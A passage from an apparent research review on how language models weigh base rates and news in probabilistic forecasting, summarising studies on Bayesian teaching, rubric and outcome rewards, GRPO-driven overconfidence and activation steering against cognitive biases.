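The weight on individual news fell from 1.02 to 0.42, and the weight on national news from 0.62 to 0.22. Wang and Liu conclude that training reduced the biases but did not eliminate them. They base this partly on the weights still adding up to well over 1. But the first three answers exactly match a rule that keeps all of the original 3%. If the training examples followed that rule, the excess came from the examples rather than a remaining bias. The clearest remaining error came after two pieces of bad news, when the household version answered −0.49 and the chief executive version −1.90, instead of 0.

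The study also can't measure how much weight a model gives the prior, because the prior was 3% in every trial. A model that always added a fixed amount would look the same as one that gave the prior more weight.

### Imitating a Bayesian

A model that gives the same answer every time, as the household version did in the first three rows, may have learned a formula for one format. The best evidence that this objection does not apply generally comes from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then saw which one the user preferred. The model had to infer the user's fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price.

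A program that followed Bayes' rule kept a probability for each of the 624 possible sets of preferences and chose the right flight 81% of the time after five rounds. Qiu and colleagues trained three small models to imitate this program, including its mistakes. They trained other copies of the models on the flights that the users actually preferred. The table shows the three models' average accuracy after the final round.

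| Task | Untrained | Trained on users' choices | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 59% | 73% |
| Hotels | 38% | 52% | 63% |
| Shopping for real products | 52% | 63% | 71% |

The model probably learned more from the Bayesian program's guesses than from the right answers because the guesses depended only on evidence the model had, so it could learn from them how to use that evidence. The right answers also depended a lot on luck. After one round, even the Bayesian program was right only 58% of the time, so many of the users' choices could not be predicted from the conversation.

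The models trained only on flights but also improved on hotels and shopping, which shows that they learned something more general than one set of numbers. They also handled flights described by two to eight features instead of four. However, every task still involved choosing an option, seeing the user's choice and adjusting, and none involved estimating the probability of a disease or an election result.

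A model trained to imitate a Bayesian also learns the Bayesian's prior. The simulated users were equally likely to have any set of preferences, so training gave the model no reason to use the base rate among real travellers, who mostly like cheap flights. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) mentions that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. With 500 human participants, this assumption let the untrained models do well immediately, though they didn't improve over the rounds as the trained ones did.

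A model's choice of flight doesn't show how much weight it gives the evidence, so the closest measure in the study is whether the model learned more from user choices that revealed more about the user's preferences, such as a choice between flights that differ only in price. The original Gemma model didn't. The version trained on the Bayesian's guesses showed this pattern much more strongly than the version trained on users' choices.

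Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, replaced part of the trained Gemma models' internal activity with activity typical of a user with different preferences. They then checked whether each model's recommendation changed when the Bayesian's would have. Giving equal weight to cases where the recommendation should and should not change, the model trained on the Bayesian's guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, while the model trained on users' choices did so 52% of the time, which is about chance. The first model therefore seems to use something like a belief about the user rather than a memorized formula for the prompt.

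But the trained model put more probability on its recommendation than the Bayesian program did. The training alone could cause this. If the program gives three flights probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it still recommends the first every time, so a model that imitates it perfectly learns to write that answer with near certainty. The model's token probabilities can therefore be much too extreme even when it makes the same choices as the program.

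### Rewarding good reasoning

Researchers can also reward the steps that lead to a forecast. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, a second language model grades each stage of an agent's research without access to the outcome. It gives scores from 0 to 2 on up to 15 criteria, including whether changes in probability reflect the evidence. It gives a reward of −1 for serious faults such as invented facts.

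On 126 Polymarket questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.221. Letting it condense its notes as it worked lowered this to 0.193, training on example transcripts lowered it to 0.162, and training with the reward for reasoning lowered it to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the market. The reward mattered more on ForecastBench, where it improved the score from 0.192 to 0.151, though a different training algorithm with the same reward reached only 0.176.

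The researchers justify ignoring outcomes partly with a review of 150 forecasts by leading models. Forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without. This shows that outcomes are a noisy measure of reasoning quality, but it could also mean that the errors rarely mattered. And if the grading model also overweights striking news, it will reward large updates it should penalize.

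### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Most recent forecasting systems are trained on questions that have already resolved, using reinforcement learning, which makes answers with higher rewards more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the Brier score with its sign reversed as the reward, so the model earns the highest reward on average by stating the true probability.

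Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, applied this to GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 106 billion parameters. It researched 1,028 events at several dates before each one resolved, using only articles available by then, and received a reward for every forecast. On later events in the same format, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 and its most likely outcome was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. (These scores are higher than usual because they add up the errors over several possible outcomes. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771.)

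Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, caused by evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, the difference between its forecast and the one a Bayesian would make from the same material. They tested trained and untrained models on each other's evidence and found that training had narrowed both gaps. The reporting gap is closer to what the prior and evidence weights measure, but it combines errors in both weights with random error.

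Other studies report similar gains. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions and found that its calibration improved by 30% to 40% and its searches per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), several rewards of this kind lowered both the Brier score and the calibration error on 965 new questions. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often.

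That last result suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Lu and Zhang found that small models tend to overestimate how often forecasting questions resolve "yes", so training could improve calibration just by teaching a model to lower its forecasts.

A simple correction can hide base-rate neglect. Suppose every training question has a 15% prior, and a model gives the prior half its proper weight (*a* = 0.5) and the evidence its full weight (*b* = 1). Multiplying all the model's odds by 0.42 would make every training forecast exactly right without changing *a*. But on a new question with a 50% prior, the corrected model would forecast 30% after irrelevant news, when the correct forecast is 50%. A reward for accuracy would penalize the neglect only if the training questions had varied priors.

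No study of outcome training seems to have measured how much weight models give to the base rate or to the news. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparing outcome training with a separate program that adjusts the forecasts afterwards, using the same data and computing power for both. If the program did equally well, training would probably have changed how models report their forecasts more than how they weigh evidence. A more direct test would vary the base rate and the strength of the news separately, and compare the model's forecasts before and after training.

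### When training makes forecasts too extreme

Ordinary training can make models overconfident. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "yes" is right 70% of the time, a model gets the highest average reward by always answering "yes", so training pushes the token probability of "yes" towards 100%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts overconfidence for this reason, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that such a reward can worsen calibration even while accuracy improves. The reward also gives a model no incentive to state its actual confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) addresses this by having the model state a confidence with each answer and adding a Brier term to the reward.

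Even the Brier score can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model answer a question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's answers are all close to 80%. Small differences between these answers affect their Brier scores about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this fourfold difference, so the model learns too little from the times the event doesn't happen. By Ye and colleagues' formula, a large group of such answers would move towards 94% instead of staying at 80%, and the pull grows as the answers rise.

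Ye and colleagues therefore left out the division. In their tests, including it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the problem. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious.

This kind of overconfidence affects the final forecast, whether that came from a base rate or from news, so it would raise both the weight on the prior and the weight on the evidence.

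Li and Rui's suggestion that training on human preferences causes base-rate neglect also remains untested. The closest evidence is *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), which starts with a small model that accurately predicts how a robot's actions will turn out. Further preference training, on comparisons between outcomes, can distort the model's probabilities, but the task doesn't test for base-rate neglect.

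### Changing a model's activity directly

*CogBias* reduces biases in language models without any training. The researchers gave two models, each with over 70 billion parameters, pairs of prompts in which one encouraged a mental shortcut and the other discouraged it. They averaged the difference in the models' internal activity between the paired prompts, then subtracted a multiple of that average while the models answered new questions. Biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. The average reduction was about 28% for the family of biases that includes base-rate problems, but this figure also covers anchoring, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo.

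Subtracting a random pattern also reduced bias, and the learned pattern did only 1.6% better, so the method is probably less specific than it sounds. Much of the effect may come from disturbing the model, which could make its answers less consistently biased without improving how it uses a base rate. In the Qwen model, the setting that worked best for this family also lowered scores on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 19 percentage points.
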